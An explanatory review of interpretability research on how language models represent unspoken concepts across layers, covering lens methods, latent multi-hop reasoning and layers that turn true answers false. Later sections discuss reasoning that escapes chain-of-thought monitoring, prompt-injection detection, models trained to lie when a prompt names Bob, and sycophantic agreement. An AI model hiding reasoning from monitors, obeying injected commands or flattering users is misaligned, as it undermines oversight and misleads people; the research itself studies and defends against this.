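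After the exchange, the model said that the passage was in French. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and when asked for the word for "hello", it answered "Bonjour". But when told to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. Across eight passages, the model's reports and inferences almost always changed to match the substituted language, while its ability to continue the text and detect foreign sentences was largely unaffected. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, so the word's presence did not reveal whether the model was using that information.

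Gurnee and colleagues describe the first kind of task as flexible and the second as automatic. Part of the difference may have a simpler explanation. They changed only the vectors at the question's tokens, so a model continuing the passage could use the passage's unchanged vectors directly, without relying on anything it had recorded about the language at the question.

An experiment on line breaks partly closes this gap because it swapped lens vectors at every position. After reading text with lines of a fixed width, the model continued it with line breaks at about the right column, although the lens showed no numbers at any position. Swapping the lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not change where the lines broke. When asked how long the lines were, the model answered "46", and the same swap changed the answer to "65". When asked for only the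 first letter of the number, the model answered "F", and the swap changed this to "S". The lens showed numbers at the most positions in this last task, even though the model never had to output one.

Across eleven passages, the model tracked line length in a form the lens couldn't read, and converted it into number words only when a question required them. A model can evidently carry a feature through to the output without converting it into words. Reporting the feature or using it in further computation seems to require a different form.

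A broader test removed the ten most active lens vectors at each position throughout a band of layers, except those for tokens among the ten most likely to come next. Even with the widest band, Sonnet 4.5 classified the sentiment of texts, judged whether sentences were grammatical and answered multiple-choice exam questions about as well as before. It did much worse at summarising, translating and writing sonnets, falling below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. It also lost most of its ability to answer two-step questions. Its performance on maths problems fell less when it could write out its working, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results in its own text.

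"Automatic" is a loose label for the tasks that survive. Gurnee and colleagues cannot predict in advance which tasks will need the J-space, and most people wouldn't call answering exam questions automatic. Many of the surviving tasks also have short answers from a small set of options. A model that has lost a good deal of information can still choose correctly among four letters, but it has many chances to go wrong when it writes a summary.

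### What the lens leaves out

Most of the variance lies outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues found some evidence of what is there by using sparse autoencoders to split the model's vectors into features and checking how closely each feature matched a few lens vectors. Excluding features that only produce the next token, the share that matched peaked at about 15%. The rest mostly tracked syntax and bookkeeping. One marked the loop variable in a piece of code that counts down, and another the first digit of a page range in a citation.

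Verb tense shows the same separation. Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for past tense from the part of the vectors outside the J-space. A past-tense sentence raised the probe's reading by about six standard deviations, yet "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. Telling the model to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past tense moved "past" up the ranking but barely changed the probe's reading. The grammatical information that probes found in BERT and DeepSeek-V3 could therefore be present in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5 without appearing on this lens.

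The lens is also limited by its vocabulary. It has one direction per token, so a concept whose name takes several tokens appears only in pieces. On one transcript it showed "black" where the concept was apparently "blackmail", and on another prompt it showed "phot" for "photosynthesis". Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a "template lens". For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages leading up to the word without using it, then derived a direction from the model's vectors at the end of those passages. This lens recovered concepts of one to four tokens about equally well, while the Jacobian lens got sharply worse as the names got longer. But because the template lens is built from passages that end where the model is about to say the word, it sometimes skips to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

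Some concepts don't match any common word, but the vocabulary of Qwen 3.6 27B includes single Chinese tokens that stand for whole phrases. Nanda found that on ambiguous text, such as the first line of what might be a poem, the lens showed tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence". Pushing the model's vectors away from these tokens made it less likely to recognise puns and verse. After "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", it normally explained the pun, but with the intervention it praised the egg's nutritional value. The finding is preliminary, because the researchers chose prompts where these tokens were prominent, and merely removing the tokens had little effect. If it holds up, it suggests that the lens misses similar content in models with English-language vocabularies, because no single token names it.

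Content outside the J-space can also affect what a model does. The researcher Pranav Viswanath reported in a forum comment that adding such content to Llama-70B had causal effects even though the model denied that anything had been added. An audit that used only the Jacobian lens to look for hidden intentions would miss such content.

### How much follows from the definition

The lens selects directions by their effect on the model's output, so we should expect changing them to change the output. To test whether these directions have a special role, Gurnee and colleagues started with concept vectors obtained without the lens. They recorded the model's vectors after "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average over other concepts. Only 6–7% of the variance of a typical concept vector lay in the J-space.

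They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. Exchanging the J-space parts of two concept vectors put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Exchanging the other parts, scaled to the same size, did so in only 5%, and this fell to zero when the researchers also stopped later layers from writing the new concept into the J-space. So naming a concept depends almost entirely on a small part of its vector. But the lens selects for naming, so this experiment would probably have favoured the J-space even if the model used quite different directions for thinking.

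The answer "Victor Hugo" is harder to attribute to how a lens vector is defined, because nothing in the construction of the vector for "French" guarantees that the model will use it to choose an author. The lens also shows planned rhymes and intermediate results in arithmetic, and changing these can change the model's output.

The model's weights also provide evidence. In the middle layers, the next feed-forward step amplifies lens vectors about ten times as strongly as random directions, whereas in the lower layers it amplifies both about equally. Some attention heads also specialise in copying lens vectors from one position to another. Gurnee and colleagues infer that the J-space serves as a common format that many parts of the model read and write. They compare it to the "global workspace" that, in one theory of consciousness, broadcasts selected information to the rest of the brain. In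 *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), two of that theory's developers find many parallels, while Patrick Butlin and three co-authors remain highly uncertain whether language models have any subjective experience.

Butlin and his co-authors also question whether wide influence implies a common format. They argue that the lens, because of how it works, should pick out directions with large effects inside the model even if each acts through a separate mechanism. One set of concepts might serve arithmetic and another creative writing, with little contact between them. They accept that Sonnet 4.5 has a special set of representations that it can report and reason with, but they are not yet convinced that these form a single system. The weaker claim, that such a set exists, is enough for choosing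 between the two accounts, because later layers can build on a concept whether or not it shares a format with all the others.

### Why the early layers look empty

The lens shows almost nothing in the first third of the stack, but that could be a failure of the lens. J replaces all the layers above with a single matrix, which is a cruder approximation the more layers it replaces. In the early layers, the lens vectors also crowd into a small part of the space, so the lens could not distinguish many concepts there even if the model did. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out such a failure.

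Two results suggest that the model itself changes near 38% depth. In the experiment with blended country names, the internal state began to settle on one country at that depth, by a measure that doesn't use the lens. The other result comes from the weights alone. Around the same depth, the directions in which feed-forward neurons write have an unusually strong connection to the next layer's attention weights, and the connection soon weakens again. The layers below may still hold concepts, but in a form that only later layers convert into something close to words.

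The tuned lens is no more informative about these layers. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, its matrix A leaves vectors almost unchanged. When Gurnee and colleagues removed its constant offset b, its readings became nearly identical to the logit lens's. Its better predictions at this depth therefore come almost entirely from b, which is the same for every input.

This strengthens the objection that the common words in Gupta and colleagues' early readings come from the lens, not the model. But they studied GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models, and removing the offset from their lenses would show whether the same is true in those models.

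### Replications on Qwen and GPT-2

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated much of the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, which has 64 layers. They used 25 texts and left out the first four tokens of each, whose vectors are unusually long. The lens recovered unspoken concepts in prompts that mixed languages or contained typos. Telling the model to think about something had a moderate effect on the lens's readings, and swapping one concept for another had a weak effect on what the model reported.

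The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, which Nanda thinks could be due to the weaker model or mistakes in the replication. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step, which he attributes to the questions being too easy. The three regions were also harder to distinguish, and the middle one seemed to consist of two or three overlapping bands. Nanda is convinced that models have a working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives partial access to it, but he is less sure that the finer details hold in other models.

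The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens on GPT-2. The self-described beginner who measured GPT-2's push toward common words also compared the two lenses on the two smallest models in the family. The logit lens ranked the model's eventual next token higher at all 11 layers tested in the smallest model and at 22 of 23 layers in the next size up, with a near tie at the remaining layer. Fitting the Jacobian lens to 150 texts instead of 30 barely helped. Leaving out the first tokens of each text improved its rankings in the early layers up to twentyfold, but the logit lens still did better at every layer tested.

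Much of this is expected from the original paper, where the Jacobian lens is also the worst of the three at predicting Sonnet 4.5's next token. A second test is harder to explain, because the logit lens also did better at predicting the tokens one to five places further on, which the Jacobian lens is designed to take into account. In the larger model, the logit lens's lead was bigger for the more distant of these tokens than for the nearest. But neither test used prompts with a known unspoken concept, so the comparison leaves open whether GPT-2's middle layers hold concepts of the kind found in Sonnet 4.5.

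### The "predictive space" conjecture after the new lens

Sonnet 4.5 doesn't fit nostalgebraist's conjecture that GPT mostly refines predictions. Its middle layers represent "orange" while it copies a sentence about a painting. They also represent line lengths and verb tenses in forms that don't resemble any token. When "France" appears in the lower middle layers, it can help the model avoid outputting "France". Even if every active lens vector predicted a future word, these vectors would account for at most a tenth of the variance.

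A looser version of the conjecture still holds, in which the concepts that Sonnet 4.5 can report and reason with lie in directions tied to words it could say at some point, in answer to some question. Gurnee and colleagues suggest this is because a language model can act only by producing tokens, so it is convenient to keep intermediate results in a form close to the vocabulary. This would also explain why the logit lens shows many of the same concepts in the upper middle layers, where they are easy to mistake for guesses about the next word.

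The conjecture may have been closer to the truth for GPT-2, the model that inspired it. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and a small model that does little reasoning within a forward pass would have less need to store concepts it isn't about to output. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether smaller models have an equally rich middle region, a less reliable one, or none.

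## Problems that need several unspoken steps

Finding "France" in the middle layers shows that a model represents the concept, but the hierarchical account also requires later layers to compute something new from it. Problems with several steps are the strongest test of this, because a layer can use only results from the layers below it. An earlier example asked for the capital of the country where the Rhine reaches the sea. If the model stores the link from the Netherlands to Amsterdam only in layer 10 but doesn't identify the Netherlands until layer 20, it can't use the link, because a forward pass never returns to layer 10. The refinement account doesn't require the model to identify the country first, since "Amsterdam" could rise in the ranking from layer to layer even if the model never represents the country.

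The number of layers therefore limits how many consecutive steps a model can take in one forward pass. If each step took ten layers, an 80-layer model could take at most eight. The model can take more steps by writing, because each token it writes enters a new forward pass at the bottom layer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that, because of this structure, long serial chains of reasoning have to pass through the written text.

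A correct answer doesn't prove that a model took the intermediate steps. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer correctly without working out the year, either because it saw her name and "United States" in the same training texts or because it guessed the United States as a common answer. Yang and colleagues excluded questions whose starting name and answer might have appeared together in training. Other researchers have looked for the intermediate step inside the model.

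### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They used attribution graphs, which *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) describes in detail. The researchers train a "replacement model" that imitates the original's feed-forward steps using features, few of which are active at once. The replacement model for Haiku had 30 million features. The attribution graph for a prompt has a node for each active feature and an edge wherever one feature affects another. The researchers remove the unimportant parts and group features with related meanings by hand.

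In the graph for this prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming group together lead to "Austin". Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues checked it by changing the features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the capital-naming group largely unaffected, and Haiku output other state capitals. When they suppressed the capital-naming group, Haiku output words that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a prompt about Oakland, Haiku output "Sacramento".

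The final answer therefore depends on an intermediate result, as the hierarchical account predicts. But Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut alongside the two steps, presumably a learned association between Dallas and Austin. Their method takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why an attention head moves information from one token to another. It also gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Dallas example shows that Haiku can combine two facts, but it doesn't show how often Haiku does so.

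### Swapping a spider for an ant

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a similar experiment on more questions. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The Jacobian lens, which ranks words by their average influence on later output, showed "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. When they swapped the "spider" lens vector with the "ant" lens vector, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

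They repeated this with 50 two-hop questions, which require two facts in sequence. Each time, they replaced the intermediate concept with a random one from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top answer in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

A swap could succeed without any second step, however. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda considers the question of which city is the capital of the country that makes champagne. The model might work out in parallel that the answer has something to do with France and that it is a capital city, and add the two together. Write f for a general "Frenchness" direction, g for its Chinese counterpart, c for "capital city" and n for "country". Then

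Paris = f + c and Beijing = g + c

France = f + n and China = g + n

Replacing France with China adds g − f to the vector, and so does replacing Paris with Beijing. If the model worked this way, swapping the country and swapping the answer should be about equally effective at any depth.

In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, or roughly 14 layers in an 80-layer model. This suggests that the model uses the intermediate concept, such as a country, before it has computed the answer, such as a city. Nanda thinks it unlikely that Sonnet 4.5 computes the two in parallel, but in Qwen 3.6 27B the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts, so that model may do so.

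A model can also use the same intermediate concept for different second steps. Gurnee and colleagues prompted a model for the capital, language or continent of France, and in each case swapped the "France" vector for the "China" vector. The model gave China's capital, language and continent. Across countries, months, animals and number words, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. Countries worked best and number words worst. Changing the "France" vector also changes the language the model gives, which would be hard to explain if that vector were only a draft of "Paris". But these prompts name the country, so they test only the second step.

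In another experiment, the intermediate step was a decision. The researchers showed the model a series of choices between A and B, ending in A, and told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. The model had to decide whether to repeat its choice or switch, then answer with one letter. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Exchanging the directions for these words reversed the choice in both versions. Nanda finds this particularly convincing because only predicting the next token would not require representing "switch" at a full stop.

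### Arithmetic in order

A problem with two intermediate results is a stricter test because the results should appear in the right order. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which requires computing 21, then 42, then 49. At the prompt's last token, the lens showed none of these numbers in roughly the first third of the layers. All three then rose in the ranking together until about 71% of the way through the layers, where they separated. 21 was the first to reach the top rank, 42 followed about eight percentage points of depth later, and 49 reached it only in the final layers. Copying vectors between forward passes confirmed that the numbers affect the answer at the depths where the lens shows them. Nanda points out that concept vectors derived without the lens gave the same order.

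This sequence doesn't by itself rule out refinement, since 21, 42 and 49 are also successively better guesses at 49. A related experiment is harder to explain as refinement. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence about the crooked painting. In the middle of "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, in higher layers, "seven". Neither number was a plausible next token, so the model wasn't revising a next-token guess.

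The same features can produce both an early guess and an intermediate result. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, Lindsey and colleagues found that its features for 4 + 5 pushed the model toward outputting "9" and also activated features that use 9 in the multiplication. A lens that shows "9" here is detecting both a wrong guess at the answer and a value the model needs to compute the right one.

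Models also don't have to take the steps a person would. To add 36 and 59, Haiku estimates the size of the sum on one path and works out on another that it ends in 5, then combines the two results to get 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it got 95, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1. Parallel paths shorten the chain of steps, so counting the steps in a written solution may overestimate how many layers the model needs.

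### A rhyme chosen before the line

In poetry, the unspoken step can involve a word that the model writes only several tokens later. Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated them.

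When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. Steering toward another final word worked only at the line break. When they injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned a word, or the features may not have captured it.

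Sonnet 4.5 showed the same behaviour. After "The soldier marched into the night", it wrote a line ending in "the coming fight". The lens showed "fight" at the start of that line. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "the morning light", so the planned rhyme also affected the word before it.

A planned rhyme is a prediction, which fits nostalgebraist's idea that models work mostly with predictions. But at "coming", the model uses "fight" as an input for choosing a different word. The sound of the first line determines the rhyme, and the rhyme helps determine the words that lead up to it, so each choice builds on an earlier one.

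### Depth that does not grow with difficulty

Csordás and colleagues looked for composition in Llama 3.1 and found no evidence of it. One of their tests, residual erasure, replaces the vector at one token and one layer with an average vector, then continues the forward pass. If the answer's probabilities change, the higher layers were still using information from that position. Repeating this for every token and layer shows up to which layer the model uses each token.

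A model that solves ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 one step at a time should still need the 7 after it has finished with the 4. But when Csordás and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B an arithmetic problem, all the tokens mattered about equally until the middle layers, and erasing them after that had little effect. The results for a two-hop question were less clear, but the upper half of the layers again showed no sign of useful computation. A second method, which uses derivatives to trace the answer back to the prompt, gave similar results.

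They also calculated a depth score. For each layer l, they measured e_l, the average effect that skipping the layer at earlier tokens has on the computation at later ones. The score is the average layer number, weighted by these effects:

d = Σ l·e_l / Σ e_l

If the effects in a four-layer model are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is (4 + 6 + 6 + 4)/10, or 2. If they are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the score is 3. A model that needs more layers for longer chains should have a higher score on harder problems. Csordás and colleagues tested 20 examples for each number of hops in MQuAKE, a set of multi-hop questions, and 20 for each difficulty level in MATH, a set of maths problems. The score did not rise with the number of hops or the difficulty level. They concluded that the models apply a fixed amount of computation to every problem, instead of breaking problems into parts and combining the results.

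### How both results can hold

These findings conflict less than they seem, partly because the tests examine different positions. By the middle of the stack, attention could have copied the 7 to the last position, and a later layer could add it to 42 there. Erasing the vector at the original 7 after the copying would have no effect, even though the addition hadn't happened yet. In Opus 4.5, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 separated at the last position, in the top third of the stack. The depth score would probably miss such steps too, because it counts effects on later tokens, and these steps lead directly to the next token.

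Averaging over all the layers can also hide a short chain of steps. Suppose each of a model's 80 layers has an effect of 1, which gives a depth score of 40.5. If a harder question doubles the effects of layers 50 to 53 and changes nothing else, the score rises only to 41.0. Twenty examples might not reveal a difference this small.

The vectors that carry an intermediate result can also be small. For 90 two-hop prompts, Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for the intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into a part that a few lens vectors could reproduce and a remainder. The first part typically held 10–15% of the variance, yet swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented it from restoring the concept to the first part. A measure of how much a layer's whole output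 changes, such as the depth score, gives little weight to a component this small.

Shortcuts would also keep the depth score flat. If Llama answers some of MQuAKE's questions by association, an extra hop in those questions requires no extra layers. One way to exclude shortcuts is to invent the facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes training models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on made-up facts and then asking questions that combine them. The models failed to combine two invented facts in a single forward pass, even though they had learned both, but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real. Perhaps brief training doesn't store the second fact in a layer high enough to use the first one's result, as in the example of the Netherlands and layer 10.

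The choice of model also matters. The successful swaps were on Claude models, while the flat depth scores come from Llama. In a smaller experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on maths problems, and all of them used more depth for later steps. A Llama model they fine-tuned did not do this on most examples. So a transformer can learn to build longer chains in higher layers, but ordinary pretraining may do little to encourage this.

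One successful intervention that rules out a shortcut is enough to show that a model can compose facts. A flat depth score can't disprove that, but it is evidence that Llama doesn't generally reserve its upper layers for harder problems.

### How many steps current models manage

Researchers can also measure how many reasoning steps a model can do by making it answer without writing out its reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, built questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. The questions combine facts that are unlikely to occur together in training texts, and a model that always gave the most common answer would score below 5%.

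Some of the models also received filler after the question, consisting of the numbers from 1 to 300. For GPT-4, the table shows the best results across several prompt formats.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

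Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop problems. The Gemini scores are less certain because Gemini has no setting that turns reasoning off. Greenblatt wrote the beginning of its answer and counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some hidden reasoning went undetected.

Filler gives the model more positions after the question where its layers can work in parallel, but it doesn't make the network deeper. The longest route from the question to the answer still passes through each layer once, and the filler numbers contain no intermediate results written by the model. Repeating the question helped about as much as adding filler. A model's score can therefore fall short of what its depth allows, perhaps because it has too few positions where it can look up a fact in time for the next step.

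Consecutive steps are much harder than parallel ones. With filler, Gemini 3 Pro got 89% of questions right when it had to recall and add two numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, but 36% when it also had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum. Claude Opus 4.5, given repeated questions instead of filler, fell from 85.7% to 7.3%. Naming an element from its number is easy on its own, so the difficulty is probably doing it in the layers left after the addition.

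The failure on four hops is worse than the drop from two hops to three would predict. Gemini 3 Pro's three-hop score is 57% of its two-hop score. If a fourth hop reduced the score by the same proportion, it would still get about 19% right, well above chance. Running out of layers could explain the failure, but Opus 4.5 has enough layers for four consecutive lookups in a table. When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated both the tables and the question, Opus 4.5 answered two- and three-hop questions perfectly and got more than 75% of four-hop questions right. Recalling a fact from the weights may take more layers than finding it in the prompt, or it may work only in certain layers.

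Later models can do far more without writing out their steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its test results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). As the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take such a student about six minutes.

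The time a person spends on a problem doesn't measure how many steps a model takes to solve it. A problem may take a student 40 minutes because it involves many separate calculations, which a model could do in parallel, or because it needs an idea that the model recognises from training. GPT-6 Astra may build longer chains of steps than earlier models did, or it may do more at each step. Swapping intermediate results at different depths, as Gurnee and colleagues did, could help distinguish these possibilities.

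## True answers that later layers replace with false ones

The more a model can work out without writing anything down, the less its written reasoning shows whether it internally represents an answer as false. The refinement account suggests also checking each layer with a lens. If each layer revises a draft of the answer, a model that replaces a true answer with a false one must do so at some layer, and the lens should show which. The hierarchical account gives less reason to expect this, because the middle layers may hold the facts behind an answer before the model has formed one.

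### Wrong examples in the prompt

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, found a reversal of this kind in 11 models. They gave each model up to 40 labelled examples of a classification task, followed by a new case. The labels were either all correct or all wrong in a consistent way, with every positive film review labelled "negative", for instance. They used the logit lens to read the model's answer after each layer.

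In the lower layers, accuracy was about the same whether the labels were correct or wrong. The two accuracies then diverged sharply, at about the same depth in almost all of the 14 datasets. In GPT-J, an open-source model with 28 layers, they diverged between layers 13 and 14. In later layers, accuracy rose with correct labels and fell with wrong ones. The table shows GPT-J's average accuracy when the researchers removed parts of the network after layer 16.

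| Version of GPT-J | Wrong labels | Correct labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full model | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Without the later layers | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| Without the later attention steps | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Without the later feed-forward steps | 38.0% | 65.8% |

Removing all the later layers is the same calculation as applying the logit lens at layer 16, so that row can't confirm the lens's result. The row below it is better evidence because the later feed-forward steps still run and the model's own output improves. The effect is much smaller in other models. Removing the later layers of GPT-NeoX raised accuracy with wrong labels only from 45.2% to 46.1%, which is within the margin of error.

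The attention heads responsible attend to the labels of earlier examples of the same class and raise the scores of those labels. If the examples label tomatoes and garlic as "sport", such a head will promote "sport" for a beet. Halawi and colleagues picked the five heads in GPT-J that did this most on a toy dataset and removed them. Across the 14 real datasets, removing them closed the accuracy gap between correct and wrong labels by 38.9% on average, with little loss of accuracy when the labels were correct. When half the labels were wrong, it closed the gap by 15%.

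If the previous 40 labels were wrong, a model that predicts text should expect the next one to be wrong too. When the upper layers replace a true answer with a false one, they are therefore improving the prediction, and this is not deception. This fits the refinement account fairly well. But the revision also depends on features from lower layers, because a head can copy the label from "tomato" to "beet" only once the model has put both in the same class. Halawi and colleagues suggest that this is why such heads sit in the upper layers.

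Even with correct labels, stopping at the layer where the two versions separate improved accuracy on most datasets, so accuracy can fall in later layers without false information.

Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens on BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, on which the logit lens works poorly. They used a test of whether one sentence follows from another, with three possible answers, so guessing would score about 0.33. Accuracy with wrong labels peaked at 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer and fell to chance by the last. The reversal is therefore not specific to the logit lens, though even the peak accuracy was only slightly above chance.

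### Detecting an attack from the whole trajectory

If wrong examples change the path of a prediction through the layers, other manipulation might too. Belrose and colleagues tested this on prompt injections, in which an attacker inserts a command to disregard the model's instructions. They gave Pythia 12B nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without an added command to print a particular wrong answer. At every layer, they recorded the log probability that the tuned lens gave to each option, which makes about 144 numbers for a four-option question and 36 layers. They then fitted standard outlier detectors to these trajectories, using only normal prompts.

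The table shows how well one of these detectors separated normal from injected prompts. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that the detector scores a random injected prompt as more unusual than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column is a baseline that measures how far the vector at the middle layer lies from those of normal prompts, without following the prediction.

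| Task | Tuned lens, all layers | Logit lens, all layers | Vector at the middle layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BoolQ, MNLI, QNLI, QQP, SST-2 | 1.00 on each | 0.61–1.00 | 1.00 on each |
| MC TACO | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

The trajectory did better than the single layer on only one task, so these results give little reason to think that the path of the prediction is what reveals an attack. Every injected prompt also contains the same unusual sentence, so a detector could respond to that sentence whether or not the model follows it. The middle layer probably represents the sentence clearly. Adding the same sentence with the correct answer in it would show how much of the score depends on the model being misled.

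### Models trained to answer falsely for Bob

In these experiments the researchers had to infer what the model knew. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) instead trained models to depart from the truth in a known way. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 datasets to answer correctly if the prompt mentioned Alice and to follow a wrong rule if it mentioned Bob. When the prompt mentions Bob, a model should call a city the capital of its region if the city is the most populous one there, and should accept a sum whose first digit is one too high.

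Mallen and colleagues trained a probe at each layer on Alice's prompts and tested it on Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the model calls a statement true exactly when it is true, so the probe could learn to detect either the truth or the model's answer. On Bob's prompts, the two can differ. Probes in the middle layers usually still tracked the truth, while some in the later layers tracked what the model was about to say. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend using the earliest layer whose probe does nearly as well on Alice's prompts as the best layer's probe.

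They scored a probe by how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance it recovered:

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score of a probe that has learned Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the score of one that has learned the true answers on Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. When trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones, it scored 0.79, about 75% of the way from a floor of 0.53 to a ceiling of 0.87.

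A probe trained on the correct answers to Bob's questions could still read them from the last layer, almost as well as from the same layer on Alice's prompts (0.862 against 0.867). The later layers change whether a probe trained on Alice's prompts can still find those answers. The middle-layer results also don't show that the model formed a true answer and then discarded it. A model can compute whether a city is the most populous in its region without determining whether it is the capital, so it may encode which city is the capital without using that fact.

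Mallen and colleagues also built a trajectory detector, which combined the probe outputs from every layer and measured how far each combination lay from those on Alice's easy questions. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. It was weakest on three datasets, including capitals, where the models' answers for Alice and Bob hardly differed, so it responds to more than Bob's name. But the name may account for some of its AUROC even on capitals, which was still 0.69 to 0.90.

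How well the true answers survive may depend on how the model was fine-tuned. For most of these models, fine-tuning changed the weights in only a limited way. Retraining all the weights lowered the best method's recovery from 76% to 69%.

### Agreeing with a mistaken user

A more common source of false answers is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on exam questions, each time telling them that the user believed a wrong option was right. The models chose that option 63.7% of the time on average. In Llama 3.1 8B, the logit lens showed no clear preference in the first ten layers. The user's option pulled ahead between layers 16 and 19, and the correct answer never gained the strong lead it has when the user gives no opinion.

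Wang and colleagues describe this as an override of what the model has learned, but these readings contain no earlier correct answer. They also showed that copying vectors between runs with and without the opinion changes how often the model agrees. In Llama, they copied the vectors at the last of 32 layers, which is close to replacing the answer itself, so the result is only weak evidence of how the answer arose.

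Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, looked for the opinion's influence before any answer is readable. They used only questions that Llama 3.1 8B answers correctly by itself and wrongly once the user names a wrong option. With the logit lens, all four options stayed near 25% up to layer 16, and then the user's option rose. To detect influence that the lens can't show, they copied the vector at the last position from the run without an opinion into the run with one, a layer at a time. If Δ is the correct option's final score minus that of the user's option, the effect of the copy is

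(Δ_copied − Δ_opinion) / (Δ_plain − Δ_opinion)

Suppose the correct option leads by 4 without the opinion and trails by 2 with it, a change of 6. If copying at some layer puts that option ahead by 1, it undoes 3 of the 6, so the effect is 0.5.

The effect began to rise at about layer 12. When Chen and colleagues instead swapped the letters of two options, so that the same correct answer had a different letter, copying had no effect until layer 17. The opinion thus reaches the last position about five layers before the model retrieves an answer, early enough to bias the retrieval. This is closer to the hierarchical account than to the view that layers revise a draft answer, because the upper layers use the opinion as an input.

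A small set of attention heads in the lower half of the layers carries the user's opinion. Removing them eliminated most of the sycophancy and barely lowered accuracy on questions without an opinion. Eight of the ten most influential heads were the same when the user described the option instead of naming it, for example as "the lightest and most abundant element" instead of "hydrogen", so these heads don't just copy a letter or a word. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the opinion is spread over more heads.

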